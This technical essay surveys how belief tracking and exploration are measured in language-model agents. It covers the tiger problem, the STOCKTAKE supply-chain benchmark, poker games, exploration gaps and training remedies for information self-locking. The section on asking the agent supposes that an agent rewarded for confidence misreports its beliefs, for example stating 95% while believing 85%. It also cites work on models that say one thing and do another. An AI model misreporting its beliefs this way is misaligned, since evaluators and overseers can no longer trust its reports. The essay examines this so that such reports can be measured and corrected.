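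Six hidden processes determine what goes wrong: demand, the reliability of the cheapest supplier, freight prices, congestion at the port, product quality, and the state of the canal. Each moves at random between normal conditions and one or more kinds of trouble. The dashboard gives readings on all six, but the readings are hard to interpret. The scorecard always rates the supplier one level better than it really is, and waiting times can be similar whether the port is slow or normal.

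When the canal is on watch, it closes the following week with probability 0.5 and has a false alarm with probability 0.2. The number of passing ships drops in the same way in both cases. After a drop, the filter therefore gives the correct probability of a closure as 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, until the next week's count. An oracle that read the hidden state would give the answer a week before it could be inferred from the observations.

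The comparison in the canal example also isn't perfectly fair, because the prompt told the models that false alarms happen but not how often, while the filter used the true probabilities. A model that put the chance of a closure at 0.5 would be 0.21 away from the filter, but that would be hard to call bad reasoning. Deb and Krishnan disclose the difference and describe their oracle as optimal only given the true model. An evaluator could remove the difference by telling the agent the probabilities, or by giving the filter a prior over them, as for the agent that doesn't know how reliable its hearing is.

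Exact filtering is possible here because the six processes develop independently and each has its own readings. Leaving aside how long each condition has lasted, the processes have 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 3,840 combinations of conditions, but six separate filters need to track only 24 probabilities in total. If a reading depended on two processes, one filter would have to track both together.

To choose an order, the oracle draws about 200 possible futures from its beliefs, tries a short list of actions in each, and takes the action that is cheapest on average. Its list has only three order sizes, so it is a strong reference and not the best possible policy. At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that ignores all the symptoms. Each week it orders enough to bring the stock on hand and in transit up to about 93 units. A model's skill score is

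skill = (cost of the simple rule − cost of the model) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the oracle)

so 0 means no better than ignoring the symptoms and 1 means as good as the oracle. In one episode, the simple rule cost $9,101, the oracle $6,932 on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, for a skill of 0.26.

Deb and Krishnan chose fifty episodes from a pool of 200, favoring those with several overlapping problems and discarding those in which the two reference policies cost nearly the same. The seed, the number that starts the random generator, fixes all the hidden events in advance, so every model and both reference policies faced the same shocks. Another language model read the reasons each model gave each week and recorded which of the six processes that model had named as a problem. The runs finished in July 2026.

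| Model | Hidden failures detected | Average delay in weeks | Mean skill | Median skill | Cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

All four models noticed most of the failures, usually in the week they began, but their skill ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. The two least skilled models were the fastest to name a problem. DeepSeek beat the simple rule more often than not, and its low mean comes partly from a few very bad episodes. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models mostly fail at acting on what they know.

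The models' written reasons give some idea of how. In one episode, Claude Sonnet 5 recognized in week 16 that the port was becoming congested and skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had nothing left to sell but still didn't order, because 104 units were on their way, though the port was delaying them. The oracle kept placing modest orders that arrived as the congestion cleared. DeepSeek overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It fixed its freight price for four weeks, paid for air freight, and ordered 80 more units when it already had 117 in transit and was selling about 20 a week.

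The measurements don't fully support the conclusion that poor decisions are to blame. The oracle doesn't see the hidden state, so missing information can't explain most of a model's shortfall. But the oracle acts on its own correct posterior, so a model can fall short of it through wrong beliefs as well as poor decisions. The case for blaming the decisions depends on the detection rates, which are much cruder than a comparison of beliefs. They show whether the model named the right problem, but not how likely, severe or lasting it thought the problem was. For example, DeepSeek's orders would have been sensible if it wrongly expected the canal to stay closed for two months.

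False alarms don't count against a model either, so one that named all six processes every week would be scored as detecting every failure immediately. The detection rate is also a hidden-state evaluation, because it compares the model's reasons with the true state rather than with the filter's posterior. The filter may also have been unable to detect some of the failures that the models missed.

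Deb and Krishnan interpret another of their results cautiously. In the episodes with long-lasting problems, between 34% and 43% of the weeks in which a model had correctly named a problem still ended with unmet demand. But every model had shortages more often in the problem weeks it diagnosed than in those it missed, probably because bigger problems are easier to see. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier.

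STOCKTAKE is a weak test of observation that depends on action, because the models' orders have no effect on the hidden events and almost all of the dashboard shows the same readings whatever a model does. The exceptions are that a model can pay $30 to learn the true state of the canal or $25 to learn that of the cheapest supplier, and that it sees how much of an order that supplier shipped only if it placed one. The oracle never buys either report, so a model that does can know more than the oracle it is compared with. But a model that never looks for evidence still receives nearly all of it, so it can't get trapped in a false belief as easily as the agent that gave up on the risky option.

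### Five games and an assumed opponent

In a card game, the hidden state is the opponent's hand, and the opponent's moves are the evidence about it. The observation channel is the opponent's strategy, which the evaluator usually has to assume. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) assumes an equilibrium strategy, which no opposing player can exploit. The paper computes this strategy with the CFR+ algorithm and uses it to get a reference posterior at every decision.

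Kuhn poker, the simplest of the five games, has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose a player holds the queen and the opponent bets. In equilibrium, the opponent bets three times as often with the king as with the jack, so the posterior for the king is 3/4. If the opponent always bets, the bet carries no information about the card, and the correct probability is 1/2. A player who had worked out that the opponent always bets would be right but would still get a belief error of 0.25.

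Kingston and colleagues had this problem because one of their four opponents always bets. They call the equilibrium posterior exact for the opponent that plays the CFR+ strategy and a benchmark for the other three. They prompted the models to assume an unexploitable opponent, and in the main runs the models had no memory of earlier hands, so they had little chance to learn the opponent's habits. Both facts make the comparison fairer. But the prompt also laid out the update in three steps, so the score partly measures how well a model follows instructions.

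The problem is worse for agents that remember. When Kingston and colleagues gave the models a summary and transcript of recent hands, the average distance from the equilibrium posterior rose from 0.25 to 0.30 for one model, from 0.28 to 0.34 for another, and from 0.29 to 0.36 for the third. The models may have reasoned worse with longer prompts, or they may have learned how their actual opponents played. The distance can't distinguish the two. (The set of games that counted toward the average also changed.)

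The three small, openly available models were Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo. Besides Kuhn poker, they played Leduc poker (which adds a shared card), Goofspiel (a bidding game), Liar's Dice, and Dark Hex (a board game in which players can't see each other's stones). At each of about 1.2 million decisions without memory, the model first chose a move. It then stated its belief about the hidden state in a separate request that didn't show it the move.

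Kingston and colleagues measure belief error by total variation rather than Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence splits the log loss neatly, but it is infinite whenever a model gives zero probability to something the posterior allows. The models sometimes did this, and a single such answer would make the average infinite.

Two artificial players serve as comparisons for the models. One always spreads its belief evenly across the possibilities. The other adopts the correct posterior at its first decision of the hand and never changes it.

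| Model | All decisions: model | All decisions: even spread | All decisions: never updates | Later decisions: model | Later decisions: never updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.250 | 0.353 | 0.175 | 0.420 | 0.491 |
| OLMo | 0.283 | 0.349 | 0.180 | 0.423 | 0.419 |
| Mistral | 0.288 | 0.342 | 0.167 | 0.428 | 0.417 |

All three models did better than an even spread and clearly worse than the player that never updates. That player has a large advantage because it is right at its first decision by construction, even if the opponent has already moved and there is something to infer from that move. First decisions are also very common. In Kuhn poker, more than 90% of Qwen's scored decisions were its first of the hand.

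The columns for later decisions are more informative, because by then the opponent has done something that should have changed the belief. In those columns, the models are about as far from the posterior as the player that never updates, except Qwen, which is somewhat closer. So the models learned little or nothing from the opponent's later moves, and part of their overall deficit comes from getting the first belief wrong.

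Because each row also contains a move, Kingston and colleagues could check whether the move was the best response to the model's own stated belief. Qwen and Mistral chose the best response more often than chance, by 19 and 17 percentage points in the games where their moves varied with the situation, but OLMo did not. Only the request for a belief described the opponent, which may account for some of the mismatch. A stated belief is also incomplete evidence of what a model believes.

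Kingston and colleagues also leave some scores unreported. The study has 60 combinations of model, game and opponent, with three belief scores for each. An automatic gate admitted 123 of the 180 scores, withheld the other 57, and recorded a reason for each one withheld. The withheld scores come from 19 combinations. In 12 of these, the model never saw two different situations from the same seat. Goofspiel and Dark Hex involve no chance, so when the model and the opponent both always respond in the same way, every game repeats the last. Two more combinations had too few distinct games. In the other five, the situation and the posterior changed, but the model made the same move and stated the same belief throughout.

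A constant belief can happen to be close to the posterior, and the gate keeps its score from being mistaken for good reasoning. But the average distances then leave out the five combinations in which the model never changed its belief, which are the clearest cases of ignored evidence. When Kingston and colleagues added some randomness to the models' answers, 147 scores passed the gate, and the average distances hardly changed.

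Their reference has two further limits. A game can have several equilibria, so a belief that is far from one posterior may be close to another that is equally defensible. CFR+ also doesn't scale to much deeper games. Kuhn poker has 12 situations in which a player has to act, while Liar's Dice with one die per player has 24,576. Exact planning is also hard to scale in the memory study, where the number of possible sequences of checks grows so fast that Wang and colleagues use the exact planner only for evaluation. Evaluators of larger tasks have to approximate the posterior, and they then need a way to choose among the approximations.

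### How errors in the model spread into the reference

A reference posterior is only as good as its prior and model, and the prior is often easier to dispute. The prior's influence fades as informative observations accumulate, but it may still be strong when an evaluator scores beliefs early in an episode.

A wrong prior may still have little effect on decisions. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, prove that for a single decision after one observation, replacing the prior P with P′ changes the lowest achievable expected cost by at most

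C · Σₛ |P(s) − P′(s)|

where C is the largest possible cost in absolute value. It follows that a planner who uses the wrong prior loses at most twice this amount. In the tiger problem, C is 100. If the correct prior for the left door is 0.6 and the evaluator uses 0.5, the sum is 0.2 and the bound is 20. The actual effect can be much smaller. An agent that hears one report and has one action left should listen again under either prior, so here the mistake costs nothing, even though the two posteriors after a report of "left" are 0.89 and 0.85.

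The theorem applies only if the priors assign similar probabilities to the *same* states, not just to nearby ones. In an example from Kara and Yüksel's 2018 paper, a hidden quantity is either 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, and a sensor reports only whether it is below 0.5. Both values give the same reading, so the best guess is 0.75, with an average squared error of 1/16. If the lower value is changed to 0.499, the sensor distinguishes the two values and the error is zero. An evaluator who rounds a robot's possible positions to a grid can similarly move a position across a sensor's threshold without noticing.

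Errors in the transition probabilities or the observation channel are more troublesome than a wrong prior because they recur at every step. Bayes' rule can also magnify a small difference. Suppose two observers assign probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 to the tiger being on the right. After three reports of "right", their beliefs are 0.65 and 0.15, so the difference has grown from 0.009 to 0.49.

For example, suppose the tiger changes doors with probability 0.01 at each step, but the evaluator's filter assumes that it never moves. After 50 listens with the tiger on the left, there will typically be about 35 more "left" reports than "right" reports, and the filter will assign the left-hand door a probability of almost 1. If the tiger then moves, the filter will need about 50 more listens to return to 0.5. A correct filter reaches 0.72 for the right-hand door after three "right" reports in a row.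 If the agent updated this quickly, its belief would be correct, but the evaluator would record a large belief error.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, give a condition that rules out such a buildup. They compare a filter that has the true parameters with one that has estimated parameters, starting from the same correct prior and using the same actions. Like the earlier condition for wrong priors, theirs depends on δ(T) and δ(Q), the smallest overlaps between the distributions of next states and of observations. If

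α = (1 − δ(T)) · (4 − 3δ(Q))

is less than 1, the expected total variation distance between the two beliefs after t steps is at most

c · (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α)

where c is proportional to the errors in the parameters. The distance then never exceeds c/(1 − α), however long the episode, and halving the errors in the parameters halves the bound.

The condition is stricter than the one for a wrong prior, which has 2 − δ(Q) in place of 4 − 3δ(Q), because a new error enters the filter at every step. When listening is 85% accurate, δ(Q) is 0.3, and α is below 1 only if the tiger changes doors with a probability between about 0.34 and 0.66 at each step. At a probability of 0.4, α is 0.62 and the belief error stays below about 2.6c. The theorem gives no guarantee for a tiger that stays put or rarely moves. Like Golowich and colleagues, Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the observation channel doesn't depend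 on the action.

Without a guarantee, an evaluator can still recompute the reference under every prior and model that a reasonable person might defend. Suppose an agent hears "left" twice, and people disagree about whether the prior for the left door should be 0.5 or 0.2. The reference posterior is 0.97 with a prior of 0.5 and 0.89 with a prior of 0.2. If the agent's belief is 0.90, the evaluator can't show that it made a mistake. A belief of 0.60 would be at least 0.29 too low under either prior.

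## Separating the choice of observations from their use

An agent that never listens for the tiger and gives each door a probability of 0.5 shows no error when compared with a same-information reference. But if the agent could have listened, it is responsible for its lack of evidence. An evaluator can count this against the agent by comparing the evidence it collected with the evidence that other actions would have produced.

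### Dividing the observation limit

Suppose an agent may listen up to three times before it has to say where the tiger is. The observation limit is 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) without listening, 0.423 after one listen, and 0.183 on average after three. No other use of its three turns gives a lower average. An agent that listens once therefore forgoes 0.240 nats of information, and one that never listens forgoes 0.510.

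If H_min is the lowest average entropy that any available policy leaves, the earlier split of the log loss into observation limit and belief error becomes

expected log loss = H_min + [E H(b*) − H_min] + E KL(b*‖b)

where the term in square brackets is the forgone information.

| Agent | Log loss | Unavoidable | Forgone information | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listens three times, updates correctly | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0 | 0 |
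| Listens once, updates correctly | 0.423 | 0.183 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Listens three times, uses only the last report | 0.423 | 0.183 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Never listens, says 50% | 0.693 | 0.183 | 0.510 | 0 |
| Listens three times, still says 50% | 0.693 | 0.183 | 0 | 0.510 |

The agent that listens once and the one that uses only its last report state the same beliefs equally often and get the same score. The score therefore can't distinguish the first agent, which needs to listen more, from the second, which needs to remember what it heard.

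Forgone information describes a policy, not a single episode. An agent that listens three times and hears "left", "left" and "right" ends up at 0.85, as uncertain as after one report, but it has forgone nothing. The amount forgone also depends on which actions and how many turns the evaluator allows. If the agent could have listened ten times, the unavoidable part of the uncertainty would be smaller, and an agent that stopped after one report would have forgone more.

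In most tasks nobody can compute H_min, but any program that uses the same actions gives a lower bound on what the agent has forgone. A program that always listens twice leaves 0.278 nats, so an agent that listens once has forgone at least 0.145. Very simple programs can be useful for this. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), language models had a limited number of queries to find good solutions. Programs that explored first and then exploited what they had found beat the models on every task and with every budget. When the task was to find the highest point of a landscape, the models often settled on a local peak early and spent most of their remaining queries close to it. That comparison is in rewards rather than nats, but it shows that better choices were available.

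### Information that is not worth its price

The policy that earns the most reward may not be the one that leaves the least uncertainty. In the tiger problem with its usual payoffs and three turns, listening three times leaves the least uncertainty about where the tiger is, but earns −3. The best policy listens twice, then opens the safer door if the two reports agree and listens again if they don't. It earns about 2.7 on average. Because opening a door places the tiger at random again, this policy ends with an average of 0.62 nats of uncertainty about the tiger's new location. That is 0.44 nats more than after listening three times, but the agent has no decisions left to make.

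Forgone information is therefore only a fault if the agent had a use for it, or if finding out was the whole task. Where the task is to earn rewards, an evaluator can measure the loss in rewards instead. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, do this by keeping what the agent has discovered and handing it to a program that makes the best possible use of it. If R is the agent's return, R_σ the program's return and R* the highest return possible, then

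regret = (R* − R_σ) + (R_σ − R)

They call R* − R_σ the exploration gap and R_σ − R the exploitation gap. In their example, the highest possible return is 15 and the agent has been earning 9. It then takes a detour that earns only 3 but reveals a route worth 12. Its regret doubles from 6 to 12, so the agent looks worse if judged by return alone, but its exploration gap falls from 6 to 3.

Grams and colleagues tested models from 2024 in grids of rooms containing balls worth 1 to 10 points. An agent could collect three balls per episode, and the layout stayed the same between episodes. In the last episode, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar normalized regrets, 0.43 and 0.38. But o1-mini's exploration gap was 0.06 and Claude's was 0.29, so Claude missed much more of what there was to find. A random walk had a gap of 0.32, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.30.

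The exploitation gaps are harder to interpret, because the prompt told the agents to gather information, and an agent that obeyed would pass up rewards it knew about. The exploration gap is also complicated, because R* is the reward an agent with complete knowledge would earn. In early episodes, the gap therefore includes balls that no agent could have found yet. The gap comes closest to measuring information the agents could have gathered but didn't in the last episode, after they have had enough attempts to see every room.

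Grams and colleagues also tried replacing their optimal program with a language model, Llama 3.3, but it didn't give reliable measurements. When a substitute makes its own mistakes, the agent's discoveries will look less valuable than they are.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) divides regret at a different point. It defines the belief-action gap as the expected reward an agent loses by not taking the best action given its own belief. The rest of the regret is the expected value of perfect state information, which is how much more the agent could expect to gain if it knew the state. Suppose the tiger agent believes "left" with probability 0.85, has one action remaining, and opens the right-hand door. Its expected reward is −6.5, compared with −1 for listening, which is the best action given its belief, and 10 if it knew the state. The regret of 16.5 therefore consists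 of a belief-action gap of 5.5 and a loss of 11 from not knowing the state.

The 11 is due to missing evidence only if 0.85 is the correct posterior. In the paper's own experiments, a language model moves through a fully visible grid, and the researchers estimate its belief from its internal activations. Since the model already has all the evidence, any uncertainty they find comes from the model itself.

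### Giving the agent someone else's observations

Another way to separate the choice of observations from their use is to let the agent explore for itself in one condition and give it a recorded exploration in the other. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated apartments of three connected rooms and twelve objects. The agent could turn, look, and walk to objects it could see, for up to 20 steps. It then answered questions about the layout, such as where one object was relative to another. Each look returned a description such as "front-left and near" in the text version and an image in the visual version.

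In the recorded condition, a scripted explorer made the observations and the models only read the log. In a further test, the models received a correct map of the apartment, which brought their scores to about 95%.

| Model and version | Own exploration | Recorded exploration | Lost by exploring for itself | Lost in building the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 72.0% | 90.4% | 18.4 | about 5 |
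| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 81.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 | about 9 |
| GPT-5.2, images | 46.0% | 57.1% | 11.1 | about 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 57.3% | 60.5% | 3.2 | about 35 |

The last column is the difference between 95% and the score with the recorded exploration. In the text version, GPT-5.2 lost most of its points through its choice of observations. It used a good log better than Gemini did but was worse at producing one. With images, both models lost far more points turning what they saw into a map, so better exploration alone would not help them much.

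The scripted explorer for text was designed to remove every ambiguity, so its logs might simply have contained more observations than the models' own. Zhang and colleagues checked this with a simpler script that turned around at each location and took only about nine steps. With these short logs, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9% and Gemini 86.7%. When the two models explored on their own, they made more observations, taking 11.4 and 13.5 steps, but learned less from them. The researchers found that GPT-5.2 tended to move on to each new door before it had finished looking around the room, and often stopped exploring too early.

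They also measured how much each text history revealed, without asking the model anything. If an object could initially be in any of M positions and C_i positions for object i are still compatible with the observations, the information gained about N objects is

1 − Σᵢ log C_i / (N · log M)

An object counts as half located when 10 of its 100 possible positions remain. This measure is close to the observation limit, with a uniform prior and each object treated separately. GPT-5.2 gained information quickly at first but ended with less than Gemini or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

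Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between a model's own exploration and recorded exploration widens as rooms are added. This is true of GPT-5.2, whose gap in the text version rose from 14.5 points with two rooms to 20.5 with four. Gemini's gap grew with images but fell from 6.1 to 3.5 points with text.

The two conditions differ in more than the evidence. A model that explores has to plan while it keeps track of what it has seen, and a scripted log is more orderly than a model's own exploration. To check whether these differences matter, an evaluator could give a model a recording of its own earlier exploration. If the model did better with the recording than it had while exploring, the choice of observations could not explain the improvement.

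*Look Before You Leap* (2026) varies the explorer instead of the reasoner. Models with different training explore a simulated household for a fixed number of steps, and the same small model, Qwen3-4B, then attempts the task using what they found. Without their findings, it succeeds 30.9% of the time. Because Qwen3-4B always attempts the task, differences in success between explorers come from what they collected or how well they described it. Qwen3-4B may fail to use a discovery that a stronger model would have used, so the results measure how useful an exploration is to Qwen3-4B specifically.

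### How training can lock both failures in place

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, found that asking bad questions and failing to use the answers can sustain each other, which they call information self-locking. They trained language models to solve tasks by asking questions, rewarding only the final result. The reward often rose during training, but the questions became no more informative and sometimes less so. If a model can't use the answers, a good question leads to no more reward than a bad one, so training doesn't reinforce good questions. If the questions are bad, the model gets little practice in using informative answers.

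Their analysis divides an agent into action selection, which picks an action given the current belief, and belief tracking, which changes the belief after each observation. To measure action selection alone, they pair the agent's rule for choosing actions with a Bayesian updater. The index is the average rise in the probability of the true state s* between the start and the end of an episode of H steps:

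I_AS = E[b̄_H(s*) − b̄₀(s*)]

where b̄ is the belief that the Bayesian updater produces. In the tiger problem the index is 0 for an agent that never listens, 0.245 for one listen and 0.396 for three.

Changing the updater can also change which actions the agent takes. Suppose an agent listens up to three times, stopping once it is more than 90% sure, but its updater makes it 99% sure after any single report. It stops after one report and misses 0.240 nats of information. With a Bayesian updater, the same rule makes it listen until two reports agree or it has listened three times, and it misses only 0.026 nats. Almost nine tenths of the information it missed was due to bad updating, which made it stop too soon. The three-part split counts the evidence the agent actually failed to collect, and the index measures how much of that evidence it would have collected with correct beliefs.

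In the experiments, Zou and colleagues used simpler measures of how informative the questions were. In one task, the agent infers a user's taste in movies by asking which of two movies the user prefers, considering only certain attributes. A question counts as informative if neither movie is better on all of those attributes. In another task, MediQ, the agent questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis, and they counted the new clinical facts in the patient's answers.

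They then held the actions fixed and changed the updater, giving the same sequences of questions and answers to the trained model and to a stronger updater, which was either a hand-written rule or a more capable language model. The final reward correlated only weakly with how informative the questions were when the model did its own updates, and much more strongly when the stronger updater did them. The evidence was identical in both cases, so the difference must come from how the updater used it. This is good support for the claim that weak belief tracking keeps the reward from reflecting the value of good questions during training.

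To test the opposite direction, Zou and colleagues replaced all the patient's answers in MediQ with "Unknown". This lowered the model's score by 10.75 points before training (from 41.25 to 30.50), but by only 5.50 points after training (from 61.00 to 55.50). The trained model also stuck to its initial judgment more, and a measure of belief consistency rose from 78.7 to 92.8. They conclude that training taught the model to rely on the initial case description instead of the conversation.

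The smaller drop shows that the answers contributed less to the trained model's score, but not why. The model may have been ignoring useful answers, or its questions may have produced few useful ones. In the second case, it would be right to stick to its first judgment. Giving the model the same useful answers before and after training would distinguish these explanations.

### An index that rewards changing one's mind

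Zou and colleagues' index of belief tracking follows the agent's own beliefs and adds up every increase in the probability of the true state, leaving out the decreases:

C_BT = E Σₜ max(bₜ₊₁(s*) − bₜ(s*), 0)

The table applies it to five agents in the tiger problem with three turns. The belief error is for the final belief.

| Agent | Belief-tracking index | Average net rise | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
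| Never listens, stays at 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listens once, updates correctly | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Listens three times, updates correctly | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Listens three times, always 99% sure of the last report | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Never listens, switches between 90% "left" and 90% "right" | 1.00 | 0 | 0.51 |

The agent that changes its mind every turn for no reason scores best. Whichever door the tiger is behind, some of these changes are toward the truth, and the index doesn't count the changes away from it. The agent that overreacts to each report also scores higher than the one that reasons perfectly. Counting the net rise would rank these five agents correctly, but an agent could still score higher by exaggerating its beliefs, because the average probability on the true state is not a proper score.

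The three agents that update correctly score 0, 0.30 and 0.52 on the belief-tracking index, so this index also depends on which actions the agent chose. The separation therefore works in only one direction, because the action-selection index does remove the effect of the agent's own updater. Zou and colleagues define the self-locked region as the one where both indices are low, and an agent that updates perfectly but never asks anything falls into it. Comparing its beliefs with the reference posterior from its own history would show that it updates correctly.

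The proofs assume that the same question always gets the same answer in a given state. A Bayesian's probability for the truth then never falls, so leaving out decreases affects an imperfect reasoner's score but not a perfect one's. The proofs also assume that increases in an agent's probability can't exceed the information its actions supply, but the agent that keeps switching scores 1.00 without receiving any information.

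Given these and other assumptions, Zou and colleagues prove that each training step can improve action selection by at most an amount proportional to C_BT, and belief tracking by at most a weighted sum of I_AS and C_BT. When I_AS and C_BT are both small, an agent therefore needs many steps to leave the region, but these limits don't imply that it stays there forever.

### Training the two abilities separately

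Zou and colleagues propose a remedy, AReW, that gives each step of an episode its own credit. Reinforcement learning normally makes each decision more or less likely according to its estimated advantage, which here derives from the final reward. AReW labels some steps as good or bad, then raises the advantage of the good ones and lowers that of the bad ones. The adjustments in each episode add up to zero, and the final reward stays the same. AReW labels a question as bad if, for example, the patient can't answer it. It generally labels a belief update as good if the update moves toward the true answer, which is known during training.

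With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate on a version of the movie task rose from 18.3% with ordinary training to 32.0% when AReW labeled only the questions, and to 80.3% when it also labeled the updates. On a hard troubleshooting task, the corresponding rates were 21.3%, 36.0% and 42.3%. AReW outperformed ordinary training in all 28 comparisons across seven tasks and two models, although once by only 0.4 points. Labeling only the questions also improved measured belief tracking, as one would expect if poor questions had been limiting it.

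The size of these gains is less certain than their direction. When the researchers flipped half of the labels at random, which makes them uninformative, the success rate on the movie task was still 30.3%, 12 points above ordinary training. It was 40.0% with a tenth of the labels flipped and 65.0% with a fifth. More noise sometimes gave a better result, so individual training runs probably vary a lot.

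In a noisy task, labeling updates by the true state would also mark some correct updates as mistakes. For example, an agent that hears the tiger behind the wrong door should shift its belief toward that door, but the label would count the shift as an error. Zou and colleagues show that labels only need to be right more often than not, with more weight on important steps, so occasional misleading reports needn't ruin training. But labels good enough for training can still be a poor test of whether a particular update was correct.

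In their 2025 paper on belief deviation, Zou and colleagues used a better measure of updating. It compares the model's update with the Bayesian update from the same belief, by taking the difference between the log probabilities they assign to the true state. Averaged over states drawn from the starting belief, this difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two updates. The measure does not reward aimless changes in belief or penalize an agent for having asked little.

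That paper assumes that the model's updating errors grow as its belief gets further from the truth. Under this assumption, the model's expected progress stops once its belief is far enough from the truth, and the rest of the episode consists of useless questions. This also distorts training, because a good early question is partly penalized for the failure that follows. In failed episodes on two tasks, the estimated advantages of early steps drifted downward.

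T³ ends a training episode early when the set of remaining hypotheses has hardly shrunk for several steps. In practice, it detects this from signs such as repeated questions. Across five tasks, T³ improved performance by up to 30 points and reduced the text generated in training by up to 34%. If the set contains every answer compatible with the history, a stall means that the agent's recent questions revealed little or nothing new. We can't tell from the stall whether the agent chose those questions badly because it had lost track of earlier answers.

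### Reading exploration errors from actions

An evaluator often has only a record of what the agent did. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for actions that no reasonable strategy would produce. Their agents move through a grid and see what a cell contains only when they enter it. Some cells contain tasks that the agent can complete only after others, and the aim is to complete a final task. The tasks have meaningless symbols for names, so a model can't guess their order from general knowledge.

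At each step, the evaluator uses the agent's history to work out where the agent could usefully go. If no known task is ready, the agent has to explore. If the final task is ready, it should go there. If other tasks are ready, it may do those or, if unvisited cells are within reach, explore. A move is an error if it neither makes progress nor brings the agent closer to any useful destination. Because an agent between two destinations could walk back and forth forever while always getting closer to one of them, the evaluator also counts closed loops and repeated visits since the last progress. Up to two visits to the same cell are not counted, since even a good explorer has to backtrack.

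An error counts as an exploration error if the agent should have been exploring, as an exploitation error if it should have been doing a known task, and as both if either would have been fine. The method doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs or a single correct route. It detects wasted actions but not poor judgment, so an agent that always heads for the least promising unvisited cell is recorded as making no errors.

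Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate explained 95% of the variation in success, while the logarithm of the exploitation error rate explained less than 1%. This is partly because an agent can't finish the task without finding the cells it needs. Good exploration may matter less in tasks where the hard part is interpreting the data. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) had agents run experiments to discover hidden rules. It classified experiments as random if they changed several variables at once and as repeated if they collected the same data again. The share of strategic experiments varied between models, but a higher share didn't necessarily go with better performance.

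Park and colleagues also gave two models a running summary of the cells they had visited, the cells still open to them and the tasks they had found. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, success rose from 51.9% to 88.9% and exploration error fell from 0.172 to 0.030. The summary contained only what the models could have worked out from their own histories, yet it removed more than 80% of the measured exploration error. This suggests that the models had mostly been looking in the wrong places because they had lost track of where they had already looked.

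## Finding out what the agent believes

To compute a belief error, an evaluator needs both the agent's belief and the reference posterior. The tiger examples gave the agent's belief, but with a real agent the evaluator has to infer it from the agent's answers, internal activity or actions, and these can disagree. For example, a language model might say that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.7, while a program that uses the model's internal activity predicts "left" with probability 0.95. The model might then open the left-hand door. If the correct posterior is 0.85, the model seems too cautious judging by its answer and too confident judging by its internal activity, while its action suggests it believes the tiger is on the right.

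### Asking the agent

The simplest method is to ask for a probability. A proper scoring rule encourages an honest answer only if the agent cares about the score. Suppose an agent believes "left" with probability b, reports r, and receives the Brier score as a penalty. The expected penalty, b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r², is smallest at r = b. Now suppose the agent also gains 0.2r from a high report, perhaps because the people who rated its answers in training liked confident ones. Its best report is then b + 0.1, so it says 95% when it believes 85%. An evaluator who treats the report as the agent's belief will record an error in reasoning that the agent didn't make.

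An agent may also have a stake in the state itself. Suppose the same penalty hurts three times as much when the tiger is on the left. An agent that assigns probability b to the left then does best to report 3b / (1 + 2b), so if it believes 50%, it reports 75%. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes such stakes as a common element in explanations of why people misreport.

Experiments with people often pay for accurate answers and assume that everyone prefers more money. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, argue that this assumption is hard to justify for a language model, and that offering one a credible reward in a simulation is difficult. When they told models that a squared-error penalty would apply to their probabilities, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed their answers about as much as when asked the original question again, while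 Llama 4 Scout changed its answers considerably more. Stable answers are reassuring, but they don't show that the penalty made the models honest, because a model that ignored the penalty would also answer as before.

Asking an agent what it believes can change what it does next. People sometimes decide differently after stating a belief, so Yamin and colleagues ask a model for its belief and its decision in separate conversations. The study of five games similarly used a separate request. But the model then works out its answer afresh, possibly from information it didn't use when it acted. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, gpt-oss-20b moves through a grid that it sees as text. The researchers examined three decisions in which it tried to walk into a wall. When they asked about the same positions separately, it correctly answered each time that the way was blocked. It may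 have known about the wall when it acted and ignored it, or it may not have considered the wall until it was asked.

The answer can also depend on how the evaluator gets it from the model. In the same study, the researchers asked 132 questions about whether a key was next to the agent in a given direction. When they took the most probable wording at each step, 67.4% of the answers were right. When they sampled ten answers to each question and used the most common one, 97.0% were right. It is hard to say which of these figures is the accuracy of "the" belief.

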